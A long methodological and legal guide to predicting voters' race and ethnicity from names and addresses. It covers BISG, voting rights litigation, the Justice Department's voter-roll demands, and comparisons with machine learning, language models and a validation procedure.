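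Two exceptions might apply, but neither is certain to. Maryland exempts identifiable private information used in research under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human subjects research. But if a review board decides that a voter file is public and the study needs no review, that exemption may not apply, and the researcher would have to rely on the exclusion for public information. A court might not consider the voter list available to the general public, because Maryland releases it only to people who swear to use it for purposes related to elections.

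Anyone prosecuted under such a law would also raise a First Amendment defense. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing. The Court treated that use as protected speech. A campaign deciding which voters to talk to has a better claim to that protection than a drug company. No court seems to have decided whether a state can stop a campaign from inferring ethnicity.

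The state laws restrict commercial vendors most. In most states they do not cover academics or campaigns, so they place few limits on most political research.

### Racial estimates as evidence in voting rights cases

Courts have wanted such estimates for decades, because American voting law often turns on facts that nobody records. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits voting rules that discriminate by race. One way to break it is vote dilution: drawing districts, or electing everyone across a whole area, so that a minority can rarely elect anyone. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show three things before a judge would consider the rest of the case:

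1. The minority group is large and compact enough to form the majority in a reasonably drawn district.
2. Its members mostly support the same candidates.
3. White voters usually vote together in sufficient numbers to defeat those candidates.

The last two amount to racially polarised voting, which an expert has to estimate because the ballot is secret. The expert uses BISG to calculate the probability that each person who voted belongs to each group, then adds up the probabilities by precinct. If a precinct's 400 voters have Black probabilities that sum to 120, the expert treats 30% of its voters as Black. The expert then uses ecological inference to estimate how each group voted from the precincts' racial make-up and election results.

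The older approach uses the census count of adult citizens instead of the voter file. This can be badly wrong where turnout differs between groups. Suppose a precinct has 500 Black and 500 White adult citizens, and 100 of the Black citizens and 300 of the White citizens vote. Based on the census count, half the voters would appear to be Black, when only a quarter were.

That difference mattered in East Ramapo, a school district north of New York City. Nearly all of its public school pupils were Black or Latino, while most White families sent their children to private schools, mainly Orthodox Jewish ones. The whole district voted on every school board seat. Black and Latino residents sued, and their expert, Matt Barreto, used BISG to estimate who had voted. The school district's lawyers preferred the census figures. In 2020 the trial judge accepted the BISG evidence and found that the elections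 violated Section 2, and in January 2021 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the ruling in *Clerveaux v. East Ramapo Central School District*.

Experts cite *Clerveaux* as precedent for using BISG, but the appeals court held only that the trial judge could reasonably prefer BISG to the census, not that BISG is always better or that other judges must accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rules of evidence have also explicitly required whoever calls an expert to show that the method is probably reliable and was properly applied. A lawyer relying on BISG in a county with few Black residents, where the method is least accurate, could fail that test, and that result would be consistent with *Clerveaux*.

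Judges had already accepted inferred race in a challenge to Texas's photo identification requirement for voting. The challengers' expert matched the voter file against identification databases and found about 600,000 registered voters with no match. Texas doesn't record race, so the expert estimated it in several ways, including Spanish surnames, a vendor's predictions and ecological methods. The estimates agreed closely. Black voters were roughly four times as likely as White voters to lack identification, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the law had a discriminatory effect. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is much stronger evidence than a single BISG estimate, and it would be good for every expert to compare several methods.

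The same appeals court had been less willing to rely on surnames alone. In a 2004 case from Bexar County, Texas, it preferred census data, in which people report their own ethnicity, to counts of Spanish surnames. That preference is sensible, but the census doesn't record who voted.

Litigation also limits a researcher's freedom to delete data. An expert witness in federal court must disclose the facts and data behind an opinion, so the other side can normally demand the file of labelled voters, though a judge can issue a protective order restricting who sees it. An expert witness may therefore be unable to follow the safest practice for a turnout study, which is to calculate the totals and discard the individual predictions.

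### What Louisiana v. Callais changed

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court made vote-dilution cases much harder to win. After the 2020 census, Louisiana drew a congressional map with one majority-Black district. A lower court ruled that this probably diluted Black votes, and the state added a second. Other voters then sued over the new map. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, Alito (2026) wrote for a divided Court that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

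The Court reasoned that Section 2 had never required the second district, so complying with Section 2 could not justify using race to draw it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, plaintiffs now need evidence supporting "a strong inference" that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Previously, they could win by proving a discriminatory result.

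The ruling also changed the *Gingles* conditions. According to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026), plaintiffs may not use race as a criterion in drawing their alternative maps, which must meet all of the state's legitimate aims, including political ones such as protecting incumbents. Plaintiffs' analysis of polarised voting must also control for party.

Under the rule about maps, experts cannot use BISG to draw districts. An expert who draws a district around areas with many predicted Black voters has used race, even though it was inferred. The expert presumably still has to count the district's Black voters after drawing it, since they must form a majority. It would be wise to have different people draw the map and count the voters, and to keep a record of what the mapmaker saw.

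Controlling for party is harder, because in much of the South most Black voters support Democrats and most White voters support Republicans. This makes it hard to tell from a general election whether people are voting by race or by party. One approach is to look at contests within a party, such as a Democratic primary. If Black and White Democrats back different candidates there, party can't explain the difference.

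Errors in predicted race make the difference between Black and White voters' choices look smaller. Suppose 90% of Black voters and 40% of White voters in a Democratic primary support the same candidate, a gap of 50 points. A researcher sorts voters by predicted race, but 30% of those labelled Black are White and 15% of those labelled White are Black. Measured support is then 75% among voters labelled Black and 47.5% among those labelled White. The gap shrinks to 27.5 points, which a state's lawyer could call weak evidence of racial voting. Careful statistics can correct some of this error, but the plaintiffs have the burden of proof, so the error weakens their case.

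An expert who used party registration to predict race can't claim to have controlled for party. This was a minor statistical problem before *Callais*, but it could now lose the case for the side relying on that expert.

*Clerveaux* also looks more fragile. The school district had argued that East Ramapo's voters were divided over school policy, not race, but the appeals court held that the plaintiffs didn't have to prove a racial motive. School board candidates there ran without party labels, so it is unclear what controlling for party would mean. BISG keeps its standing as a method, since *Callais* isn't about how to estimate race, but a good estimate is now enough in fewer cases.

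Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the decision left Section 2 "all but a dead letter" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*). The majority replied that its interpretation was the best reading of the text and kept the Act within Congress's powers. Kagan's prediction seems closer to the truth for redistricting, because a state that can explain its map as partisan can answer most claims, and intent is hard to prove without an incriminating document.

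Mapmakers who work for governments face the opposite danger. According to FindLaw, complying with Section 2, properly interpreted, can still justify some use of race. But a legislature can no longer safely rely on an expert's finding of polarised voting to create a majority-Black district, and a lower court's earlier ruling did not protect Louisiana. Replacing census race data with a BISG score would not help, because the score is only a proxy for race. The constitutional limit applies to governments, so a university or campaign that infers race for its own work doesn't violate it.

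Demand for these estimates will probably shift to cases under state voting rights acts. California, New York and several other states have such acts, some of which make polarised voting easier to use in court than Section 2 ever did. Opponents will surely argue that *Callais* undermines those laws as well.

### The lending precedent

BISG's strongest official endorsement came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which used it to check whether car lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more. The bureau had no direct way to check because lenders generally may not ask car loan applicants about their race. In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty after the bureau and the Justice Department accused it of overcharging minority borrowers. The bureau published its method the next year.

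Lenders objected that the method was inaccurate. A study for their trade association found that counting people as Black only when BISG gave them at least an 80% probability of being Black identified just 24% of Black borrowers. This was a fair criticism of the cut-off, but the bureau's published method used the probabilities themselves instead. The compensation was harder to defend, because a tool for estimating group differences was used to decide which individuals might receive Ally's money.

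The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's use of BISG is now mostly a historical precedent. Congress cancelled the bureau's guidance on car lending in 2018. In April 2025 the bureau's leadership told staff to stop bringing discrimination cases based only on statistics, and in November it proposed removing from its lending rules the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. These changes do not make BISG illegal, but an expert testifying in court should now say that the federal government relied on the method in the past, not that it still does.

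### The Justice Department's demands for voter rolls

The Justice Department began collecting voter files, which people use to estimate race, while another part of the federal government was losing interest in such estimates. Since May 2025 the department has asked nearly every state for its complete, unredacted file, including the driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers that states normally remove before release. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the effort "unprecedented" in *United States of America v. Evans* (2026).

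According to the Brennan Center's *Tracker of Justice Department Requests for Voter Information* (2025), the Justice Department had asked at least 48 states and Washington, DC, for voter information by 10 November 2026, and at least 16 states had handed over complete voter lists. Nine are in the South (Texas, Florida, Tennessee, South Carolina, Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Mississippi), five are in the Midwest (Ohio, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska and South Dakota), and the other two are Alaska and Wyoming. Most of the other states gave only the public version or nothing. Rivas (2026) puts the number of complying states at 18 or more, based on the court record, in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*.

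Alaska was one of the more cooperative states. In December 2025 it sent the department voters' full names, birth dates, home addresses and either licence numbers or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. It also signed an agreement to "clean" its list when the department told it to. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Groups Sue Alaska Division of Elections* (2026) announced a suit on behalf of the League of Women Voters of Alaska and the Alaska Black Caucus. The groups argue that the handover violated Alaskans' right to privacy and want the federal copies destroyed. The case was still at an early stage in October, according to the *Tracker* (2026) maintained by the State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin.

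The department sued 30 states and Washington, DC, to get the rest. Judges have dismissed 28 of the 31 suits, Oklahoma settled by agreeing to hand over its data, and the cases against Hawaii and Idaho are on hold until an appeals court rules on similar ones. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) counted eight Trump appointees among the judges in the first 26 cases to reach a final ruling, so it is hard to attribute the results to partisanship.

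The department's main argument relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which Congress passed partly because southern officials were destroying or hiding records that would have proved they kept Black people off the rolls. The act requires election officials to preserve records that "come into" their possession and to show them to the attorney general, who must state the basis and purpose of the demand.

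In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected this argument in a case from Michigan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Benson* (2026), the court reasoned that the statewide list never came into officials' possession because they make it themselves from the registration forms they receive from voters. The court also held that the department had failed to state a basis and purpose for its demand.

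The department may be able to fix the second fault. When the Sixth Circuit refused to rehear *United States v. Benson* in August, one judge wrote that the problems were "curable" and did not permanently limit the government's right to voter records. The judge added that the full court might need to consider the issue later, so the question remains open for states.

A separate case challenged the whole programme. On 9 October 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan cancelled the department's policy of collecting, analysing and sharing voter lists nationwide, ruling that it exceeded the department's powers and broke the Privacy Act, among other laws. The ruling also covers lists that states gave voluntarily. The department appealed a week later, and on 2 November the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the order during the appeal (*Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*,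 2026). Sooknanan answered the department's argument that its letters were only polite requests by pointing out that they used the word "demanding" and that the department had sued every state that refused.

The ruling leaves states free to check their own voters against SAVE, the federal citizenship database, but the government's use of SAVE is itself in dispute. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused in September to suspend a ruling against that use. The Supreme Court has apparently stepped in since then, because CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026) links to a report that the justices allowed the use of a database to review voter rolls.

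### What this means for files with ethnicity added

The Justice Department passed voter lists to the Department of Homeland Security, which ran them through SAVE. Sooknanan found that the policy had removed American citizens from the rolls in their home states. Naturalised citizens are especially likely to be flagged, because federal records can be out of date for people who became citizens after getting a Social Security number. The Brennan Center reports that, according to internal correspondence, Homeland Security was also using the records to try to enforce immigration law. Axios' *DOJ's voter roll crusade hits a courthouse wall* (2026) reports that immigration investigators obtained individual voters' files in at least two counties.

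Just before the November 2026 election, a judge ordered the government to stop sending local officials lists of "likely noncitizen" voters. Government lawyers admitted that the lists had wrongly flagged many citizens, according to *Judge blocks Trump administration scheme to disenfranchise voters*, a press release from EPIC, a privacy group involved in the case.

Other claims are still fears or allegations. Cathy Bissoon, one of the judges who dismissed the department's suits, wrote that officials' public statements showed they intended to build a national voter database that could be used as a weapon in future elections. EPIC's *Voting Rights and Privacy Organizations Sue Trump-Vance Administration* alleges that Homeland Security has already compiled such a database, with data from at least 47 states. Another fear is that officials will use inferred ethnicity to choose whose citizenship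 to question. The rulings against the department concern citizenship checks, and they don't find that anyone added predicted race to the lists.

The government could infer voters' race without a researcher's help. BISG needs only a name and address, and the public version of most states' files contains both. The court victories mainly protect licence and Social Security numbers, which BISG doesn't use. A researcher's labelled file would still save officials some work, and a federal commission had requested a ready-made column of this kind, the Texas surname flag.

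Five of the 16 states that gave the federal government complete lists (Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee) ask voters for their race when they register. If those lists included every field, the federal government already has self-reported race for millions of people, who gave it to their state for a different reason. If an election office hired a university to fill in missing race with predictions, it would be adding guesses to a record that could also be given to the federal government. Researchers should turn such work down, or at least make sure that the predictions never enter the official file.

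The Civil Rights Act of 1960 covers election officials, so the Justice Department couldn't use it to demand a professor's data, but a grand jury or a party to a lawsuit could still subpoena the file. At a public university, the file might also count as a state record that anyone can request, although many states exempt unfinished research. The researcher's university should determine whether others could obtain the file before the study begins, because destroying it after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

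## Choosing a method and testing whom it gets wrong

Most papers promote their method for predicting voters' ethnicity with a single accuracy figure, which is a poor guide to choosing between methods. In North Carolina's 2018 voter file, 71% of voters had described themselves as White, so software that labelled everyone White would have been 71% accurate without identifying any Black voters.

### Recall, false positives and group size

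Three figures for each group are much more useful than overall accuracy:

- recall, the share of the group's actual members whom the method assigns to it
- the false-positive rate, the share of everyone else whom the method wrongly assigns to the group
- precision, the share of people on the labelled list who really belong there

Precision depends on the size of the group as well as on the method. Suppose a method has 80% recall and a 3% false-positive rate for a group that makes up 5% of voters. Out of 10,000 voters, 500 belong to the group, and the method finds 400 of them. It also wrongly labels 285 of the other 9,500 voters, so only 58% of the 685 people on its list belong to the group. With the same recall and false-positive rate, that share would be 90% if the group made up a quarter of voters, and 21% if it made up 1%.

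A campaign trying to send leaflets to the right homes should care most about precision, while a turnout researcher should care more about recall and about whether the people the method identifies resemble those it misses.

*Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2024) provides the figures needed to calculate precision for real voters. Argyle and Barber ran BISG with surname, census tract and party registration on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, gave each voter the most likely label, and compared it with the voter's self-reported race. The last column of the table is calculated from the three before it.

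| Group and state | Share of voters | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Florida | 64.8% | 93% | 24.7% | 87% |
| White, North Carolina | 71.2% | 93% | 31.6% | 88% |
| Black, Florida | 13.8% | 67% | 2.9% | 79% |
| Black, North Carolina | 23.0% | 66% | 5.1% | 79% |
| Hispanic, Florida | 16.8% | 85% | 3.7% | 82% |
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 2.9% | 76% | 1.5% | 60% |
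| Asian, Florida | 2.0% | 53% | 0.8% | 57% |
| Asian, North Carolina | 1.3% | 66% | 0.8% | 52% |

BISG's overall error was about 15% in both Florida and North Carolina, but it was much higher for some groups. BISG missed a third of Black voters, nearly half of Florida's Asian voters, and almost everyone who had ticked "Other". The errors mostly ran in one direction, with BISG labelling a quarter of Florida's non-White voters and almost a third of North Carolina's as White.

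### Errors that follow income

Missing a third of Black voters would matter less if they were a random sample of Black voters. To check, Argyle and Barber grouped voters by the median income of their census tract and calculated the error rate at each income level.

The error rate for Black voters rose steeply with tract income. BISG misclassified about half of those in tracts with a median income between $50,000 and $60,000, and nearly all of those in the wealthiest tracts. In contrast, the error rate for white voters was highest in the poorest tracts. Errors for Hispanic voters rose more gently with income, and for Asian voters they stayed near 50% throughout. The patterns were similar when Argyle and Barber replaced income with education, home ownership, how often people voted or whether they gave money to campaigns.

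Black and White Americans share many surnames, so BISG labels a Black voter named Johnson or Brown as White if they live in a mostly White suburb. Wealthy tracts are more often mostly White, so Black voters who live in them are more likely to be mislabelled. Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive, so the neighbourhood matters less for voters who have them. Surnames that women take on marriage cause further errors.

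The labels also distorted estimates for Black North Carolinians. The typical tract income of voters labelled Black was 15% too low, and the estimated Black share of campaign donors was 8.8% when the true share was 12.3%. By self-reported race, 62.9% of White and 58.6% of Black adult citizens voted in the 2016 general election, a gap of about 4 points. With BISG labels, the figures were 69.1% and 38.7%, a gap of 30 points.

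Argyle and Barber's estimate of Black turnout was off by 20 points, while Imai and Khanna's predictions for Florida came within about a point of true turnout. The two teams calculated turnout differently. Argyle and Barber divided the number of voters labelled Black by the census count of Black adult citizens, so a Black voter mislabelled as White was missing from the numerator but still counted in the denominator. Imai and Khanna kept each voter's probabilities and used predictions in both the numerator and the denominator, so many of the errors cancelled. The 20-point error therefore mostly reflects one way of using BISG. The link between error and income is a more general problem, because it can bias any comparison that involves wealth or political activity.

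Argyle and Barber also proposed a correction. They fed the BISG probabilities into a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, along with each voter's party, age, sex, donation history and neighbourhood. They trained it on Florida's voters with extra weight on small groups, then applied it to North Carolina. The correction reduced the share of Black voters missed there from 34% to 27% and brought the estimate of Black turnout within about 3 points of the actual figure. It slightly raised the share of White voters misclassified, from 6.9% to 8.3%.

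The correction mainly helps with Black voters. It made the estimate of Hispanic turnout slightly worse, at 39.7% when the true figure was 29.9%. It also uses party and donations as inputs, so it is unsuitable for studying how racial groups vote or give money.

### BISG against machine learning

Argyle and Barber trained their model in one Southern state and tested it in another, so their results don't show how well such models would work elsewhere. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* reports a harder test, using about 26 million voter records from Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and part of California. Each machine learning model was trained on three of the states and then used to predict race in the fourth.

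Neither approach was clearly better with only surnames and census blocks, the inputs to ordinary BISG. When first and middle names were added, machine learning classified individuals better in every state. A simple regression did about as well as the more elaborate models.

For estimating the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, BISG was among the best methods in Florida, where political scientists had first tested it, but it overestimated the White share of neighbourhoods in the other three states. It underestimated the Black share in the three Southern states and overestimated it in California. A researcher who raised Black estimates to correct for the Southern error would make the Californian estimates worse.

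### Asking a language model

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested a much simpler method. It gave six large language models a voter's name and county and asked them to choose from a list of groups, without examples or training for the task. The test used 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, split equally in each state among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

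The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, classified 83.8% of the Florida voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. In North Carolina the scores were 83.5% and 68.9%. The table shows recall in Florida for BISG and three of the models.

| Florida voters | BISG (surname and county) | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 87% | 88% | 91% | 70% |
| Black | 49% | 82% | 49% | 43% |
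| Hispanic | 89% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Asian | 49% | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| All | 68% | 84% | 71% | 62% |

GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, outperformed BISG overall but did not identify any more Black voters. Language models therefore vary too much to recommend as a class, and researchers have to test the particular model they plan to use.

Because the four groups are the same size, the accuracy figure is the average of the four recalls. This gives each group equal weight, but it doesn't show how accurate a labelled list would be in a real electorate. Only about 2% of Florida's voters are Asian, compared with 25% of the sample, so a far larger share of the voters the model labels Asian would be mislabelled in the real electorate than in the sample.

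The BISG benchmark is also weak. Dasanaike located voters only by county, and a Florida county can have more than two million residents. When Argyle and Barber used census tracts and party registration, BISG identified 67% of Florida's Black voters instead of 49%. The benchmark also used surnames alone, while the language models were given full names. When Gemini was given only the surname and county, its Florida score fell to 76.0%, so about half of its lead came from the extra names, which BISG can use too.

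A better comparison uses a dataset of local elected officials that Lee and Velez (2025) assembled in *Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale*. Gemini scored 90.4% on 1,000 of these officials. On the dataset, ordinary BISG scored 84.5%, and a version with first and middle names scored 85.4%. Gemini still leads, but by 5 to 6 points rather than 16. Even that lead may overstate how well the model works, because it could have learned from news stories that describe a mayor's race. Ordinary voters rarely appear in such stories, although a model could also have learned from North Carolina's voter file, which is online. Scores were similar for Florida, whose file is harder to get, so memorised records probably explain little of the result.

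Dasanaike also repeated the income test with North Carolina voters. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest ZIP code areas and more than 65% in the richest, and its error rate rose 3.7 percentage points for every $10,000 of median income. Gemini's error rate showed no statistically significant trend, though the result was close (p = 0.06). This is probably the strongest argument for using language models in turnout research, because errors unrelated to income do less damage than errors that rise with it. For Hispanic voters, however, both methods made more errors as income rose.

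### Sects, castes and the wording of the question

Lebanon has no census name table, but its voter file records each voter's religious sect, so Dasanaike could check the models against 500 voters from each of seven sects. Gemini was right 64% of the time overall. It correctly identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, 86% of Shia, 77% of both Sunnis and Maronites, 55% of Druze and 45% of Roman Orthodox. It identified only 12% of Roman Catholics, while random guessing among the seven sects would find 14%. The Christian sects share many names, which limits how well a model can tell them apart.

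The Indian results depended just as much on local naming habits. Gemini correctly sorted 129 of 130 members of parliament into Scheduled Castes (the Dalit communities at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) and Scheduled Tribes (indigenous communities), but these people are famous and the seats reserved for each category are public knowledge. In two harder tests, Gemini had to choose among four official caste categories. It scored 74% on land records from Bihar, where many surnames signal caste, and 57% on elected village heads in Rajasthan, where fewer do. It identified 97% of the Scheduled Caste people in the Bihar records but only 48% of those in the Rajasthan data.

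Each of those two tests had only 75 people per category, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the states is too big to be chance. A researcher who validated the method in Bihar and used it in Rajasthan would miss about half of the people the study was probably about.

Dasanaike also compared the models' totals with census figures in six countries. Gemini classified 13.9% of Indian voters as Muslim, against 14.2% in the census, but only 0.2% of Costa Ricans as Indigenous, against 2.4%. Even a close match is weak evidence that the labels are right, because people wrongly added to a group can balance people wrongly left out.

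The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. On 300 Florida voters, six versions of the prompt gave accuracies from 75.7% for the least detailed to 81.3% for the most detailed. Dasanaike considers this reasonably robust, but on a subsample of 300 Florida voters Gemini beat BISG by only 4.9 points, so a badly worded prompt could lower accuracy by about as much as the model improves on BISG. Asking models to reason at length before answering changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.4. A researcher should settle on the prompt before seeing any results and publish it word for word.

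Open models, which researchers can download and run without relying on an outside company, did worse. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 76.2% in Florida and correctly identified 61% of Black voters, compared with 82% for Gemini.

### Surnames missing from the census table

When a voter's surname is missing from the census table, BISG predicts from the neighbourhood alone. Dasanaike and Imai found that 12% of voters in their Florida and North Carolina samples had such a surname. The counts in a table in their paper imply rates of about 30% for Hispanic voters, 19% for Asian voters and 10% for White voters. Their text gives only 10 to 12% for Hispanic voters, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Some of the missing names are double surnames such as Martinez-Vega, though a person would find both halves informative about ethnicity.

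For voters whose surnames are not in the table, a neural network's estimate is much more accurate than the neighbourhood guess. The best version was trained on the full names of two million voters in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in the estimated Hispanic share of a tract from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0. Among all voters, the error fell only from 4.5 to 4.0, because most surnames are already in the table. The gain for Hispanic voters was smaller in Florida, which has a larger Hispanic population than the states that supplied the training data.

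Dasanaike and Imai suggest that these missing surnames largely explain the link between BISG's errors and income, but their evidence doesn't support that for Black voters in general. They plotted error against income for people with unlisted surnames, and the trend did weaken once the network supplied an estimate. But Argyle and Barber's explanation concerns voters with surnames like Johnson and Brown, which are in every census table. A researcher who fixes the missing surnames should still expect BISG to miss Black voters in wealthy suburbs, where first names would help more.

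### Starting from lists of typical names

Most countries have no table linking names to ethnicity. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with a list of up to 1,000 typical surnames for each group, which a language model can write. The software scores every surname on the voter file by how closely it resembles each list and clusters surnames with similar scores. It then compares places to work out which groups the people in each cluster belong to.

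Suppose 28% of voters have a surname from one cluster in an area that is 80% Hispanic, and 10% do in an area that is 20% Hispanic. The only pair of rates that fits both areas is 34% for Hispanic voters and 4% for other voters. The method uses these rates in the BISG formula instead of the census surname figures.

This is ecological inference applied to names. Like Goodman's regression, which did badly on Florida turnout, it assumes that a group does not differ from place to place in the trait being studied. Names seem to satisfy this assumption better than turnout does. Chasalow and colleagues found that differences between counties explained less than 1% of the variation in names within any group in Florida and North Carolina.

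The language model's surname lists are inaccurate when used directly. Only 17% of Florida voters whose surnames were on its Asian list were Asian, partly because most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The geographic step corrects much of this error. The final predictions were almost as good as standard BISG for White voters in both states and Hispanic voters in Florida, but worse for Black and Asian voters.

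Chasalow and colleagues also offer a way to check a list when nobody's true group is known, by comparing how common its names are in different areas. In Florida, the check estimated the share of each group that its list covered to within 6 percentage points. It was less reliable on precision, the share of people matched by a list who belong to the group. It estimated 97% for the Hispanic lists, when the true figure was just over 80%. The check can identify a bad list, as it did with the Asian one, but a good result doesn't show that a list is accurate.

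The method requires the number of people from each group living in each area. Lebanon hasn't held a census since 1932, so Chasalow and colleagues took those figures from the voter file, which records sect. In a country whose voter rolls don't record religion, a researcher would need another source. One version of the method doesn't use these figures, but it requires surname lists that hardly overlap, and 57% of Lebanese voters had a surname on more than one sect's list.

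### Correcting BISG's totals

Greengard and Gelman (2024), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, measured the error caused by BISG's assumption that surname and area are independent within each group. They took the racial make-up of each surname and each county from the Florida voter file, ran BISG with these exact figures, and tested it on the same voters, so any remaining mistakes had to come from the assumption.

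BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of counties it missed at least a quarter of them, even though its statewide count of Hispanic voters was only 1.9% too high. Overcounts in a few large counties must have offset these undercounts in the state total. A researcher who checked only the statewide figure would have missed the county errors and approved the method. The undercount of Asian and Pacific Islander voters was about as widespread.

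Greengard and Gelman correct BISG with raking, an old survey technique that adjusts estimates repeatedly until they add up to known totals. The totals are the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the voter file, and the racial make-up of the state's registered voters, from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. In Florida in 2020 this reduced the average error from 10% to 4%, and in North Carolina from 7% to 3%.

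The test somewhat favored the method. The survey and the voter file give different numbers of voters for each race, so Greengard and Gelman selected voters to match the survey before measuring these errors. In a state with no race on file, any mistake in the survey would carry over into the estimates. They also worked with whole counties, so the benefit for smaller areas is untested. But the correction takes little work, and they have published predictions for five states without recorded race, including Ohio.

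### Adding photographs

Lee and Velez used names and faces to infer the race of more than 16,000 American mayors and city councillors. They searched the web for each person's name, took the five most recent photographs, and ran them through a neural network that predicts race from faces. The photographs often showed someone else with the same name. They then used a regression to combine the network's predictions with the racial make-up of the surname.

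This combination misclassified 11.2% of the officials, compared with 18.1% for surnames alone, 18.8% for photographs alone and 14.6% for the version of BISG with first and middle names. The two sources compensated for each other's errors, since surnames alone labelled 88% of Black officials as White and photographs alone labelled 83% of Hispanic officials as White.

Leaving out addresses avoids a problem specific to studies of politicians. In Ferguson, Missouri, two-thirds of residents are Black, and BISG, which uses addresses, labelled 36% of the candidates in local elections as Black when only 5% were. A study that used those labels to test whether Black cities elect Black councils would find far more Black representation than there was. Across the dataset, the chance of electing a Black official was 32 points higher in a city that was 42% Black than in one that was 1% Black. The estimated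 difference was 48 points with BISG, 2 points with surnames alone, and 22 points with names and photographs combined, which was the closest but still about a third too low.

The reference labels came partly from paid workers' judgements of the officials' race, which probably favours a method that also analyses faces. Perceived race may be the right measure for politicians, but a turnout study needs voters' own descriptions of their race. Nikki Haley, the former governor of South Carolina, registered to vote as White in 2001 but publicly describes herself as Asian or Indian American.

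Nobody should apply this method to a voter file. Collecting photographs of millions of private citizens is a serious intrusion for a few points of accuracy, and in the European Union the AI Act's ban on inferring race from biometric data would probably apply. Lee and Velez report that the public finds it more acceptable to classify officials than voters.

### Choosing where to start

For a study of broad racial groups in the United States, BISG is still the sensible starting point. It should use census blocks or tracts rather than counties, first names as well as surnames, and a name model for surnames missing from the table. Raking is worth adding if the study compares counties. If the study depends on finding Black voters in mostly White areas, a machine learning model or a good language model may do better and is worth testing alongside BISG.

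Researchers inferring religion, caste or national origin may have only a language model or a list of typical names to start with. These categories also have the least published evidence, and wrong or leaked labels for them can do the most harm, so a local test is even more important.

### A validation procedure

Published results can't show whether a method works for a new state and a new question, so the researcher has to check this in five steps.

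**1. Collecting a labelled local sample.** The first step is to draw voters at random from the file under study and ask them their race in a survey. Dasanaike suggests that researchers could instead label a small sample by hand. But someone who guesses race from a name uses the same evidence as the software, so the two will share mistakes, and agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

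The sample has to be large enough for the smallest group that matters. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 members of the group. If the group is 5% of voters, a simple random sample would need about 5,000 replies. The researcher can cut the cost by sampling more heavily where the group is concentrated and then weighting the answers, but the sample must still include voters from areas where few members live, because BISG is most likely to miss members there. It must also include voters whom the method did not assign to the group, because a survey of only the voters it did assign can measure precision but can't show whom it missed.

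**2. Researchers should choose the method on one half of the sample and test it on the other.** If they try six prompts and report the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The score on the second half avoids this bias, as long as nobody looks at that half before choosing.

**3. Errors by group.** The researcher should calculate recall, the false-positive rate and precision for each group, then the same figures for rich and poor areas, cities and countryside, and men and women. With small samples, some of these figures will be too uncertain to use, and the researcher should say which.

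**4. Each outcome needs its own error check.** A turnout study should compare recall among people who voted with recall among people who didn't. Suppose 1,000 registered voters are Black and 600 of them voted. A method finds 60% of those who voted and 80% of those who didn't, perhaps because people who vote more often live in wealthier, whiter areas. Of the Black registrants it finds, 360 voted and 320 didn't, so their turnout appears to be 53% instead of 60%. If it had found 68% of both groups, it would have missed just as many people but estimated turnout correctly. Studies of party support or donations need the same comparison for those outcomes, because a method that passes for turnout can still fail for them.

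**5. Deciding in advance when to stop.** The researcher should write down the smallest gap worth reporting and the largest error the study can tolerate, with half of that gap as a reasonable limit. The researcher should then calculate the gap twice in the labelled sample, first from people's own answers and then from the predictions. The difference is the method's error, and the researcher should abandon the predictions unless the sample shows that this error is within the limit.

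Suppose a 6-point turnout gap would be worth reporting, so the error limit is 3 points. In the labelled sample, the predictions overstate the gap by 2 points, with a margin of error of 3 points. The true error could be as large as 5 points, so the method hasn't passed. The researcher can collect more answers, try another method on fresh data, or stop, but can't lower the standard after seeing the result.

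If the method fails, the researcher can still use the labelled sample to estimate the statewide gap without predictions. If the predictions are for individual counties, the test has to cover the kinds of county involved. A good result in Cleveland is not evidence that the method works in a rural county with 200 Black voters, so the researcher should leave that county out unless the sample has enough answers from places like it.

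## Turning uncertain predictions into group estimates

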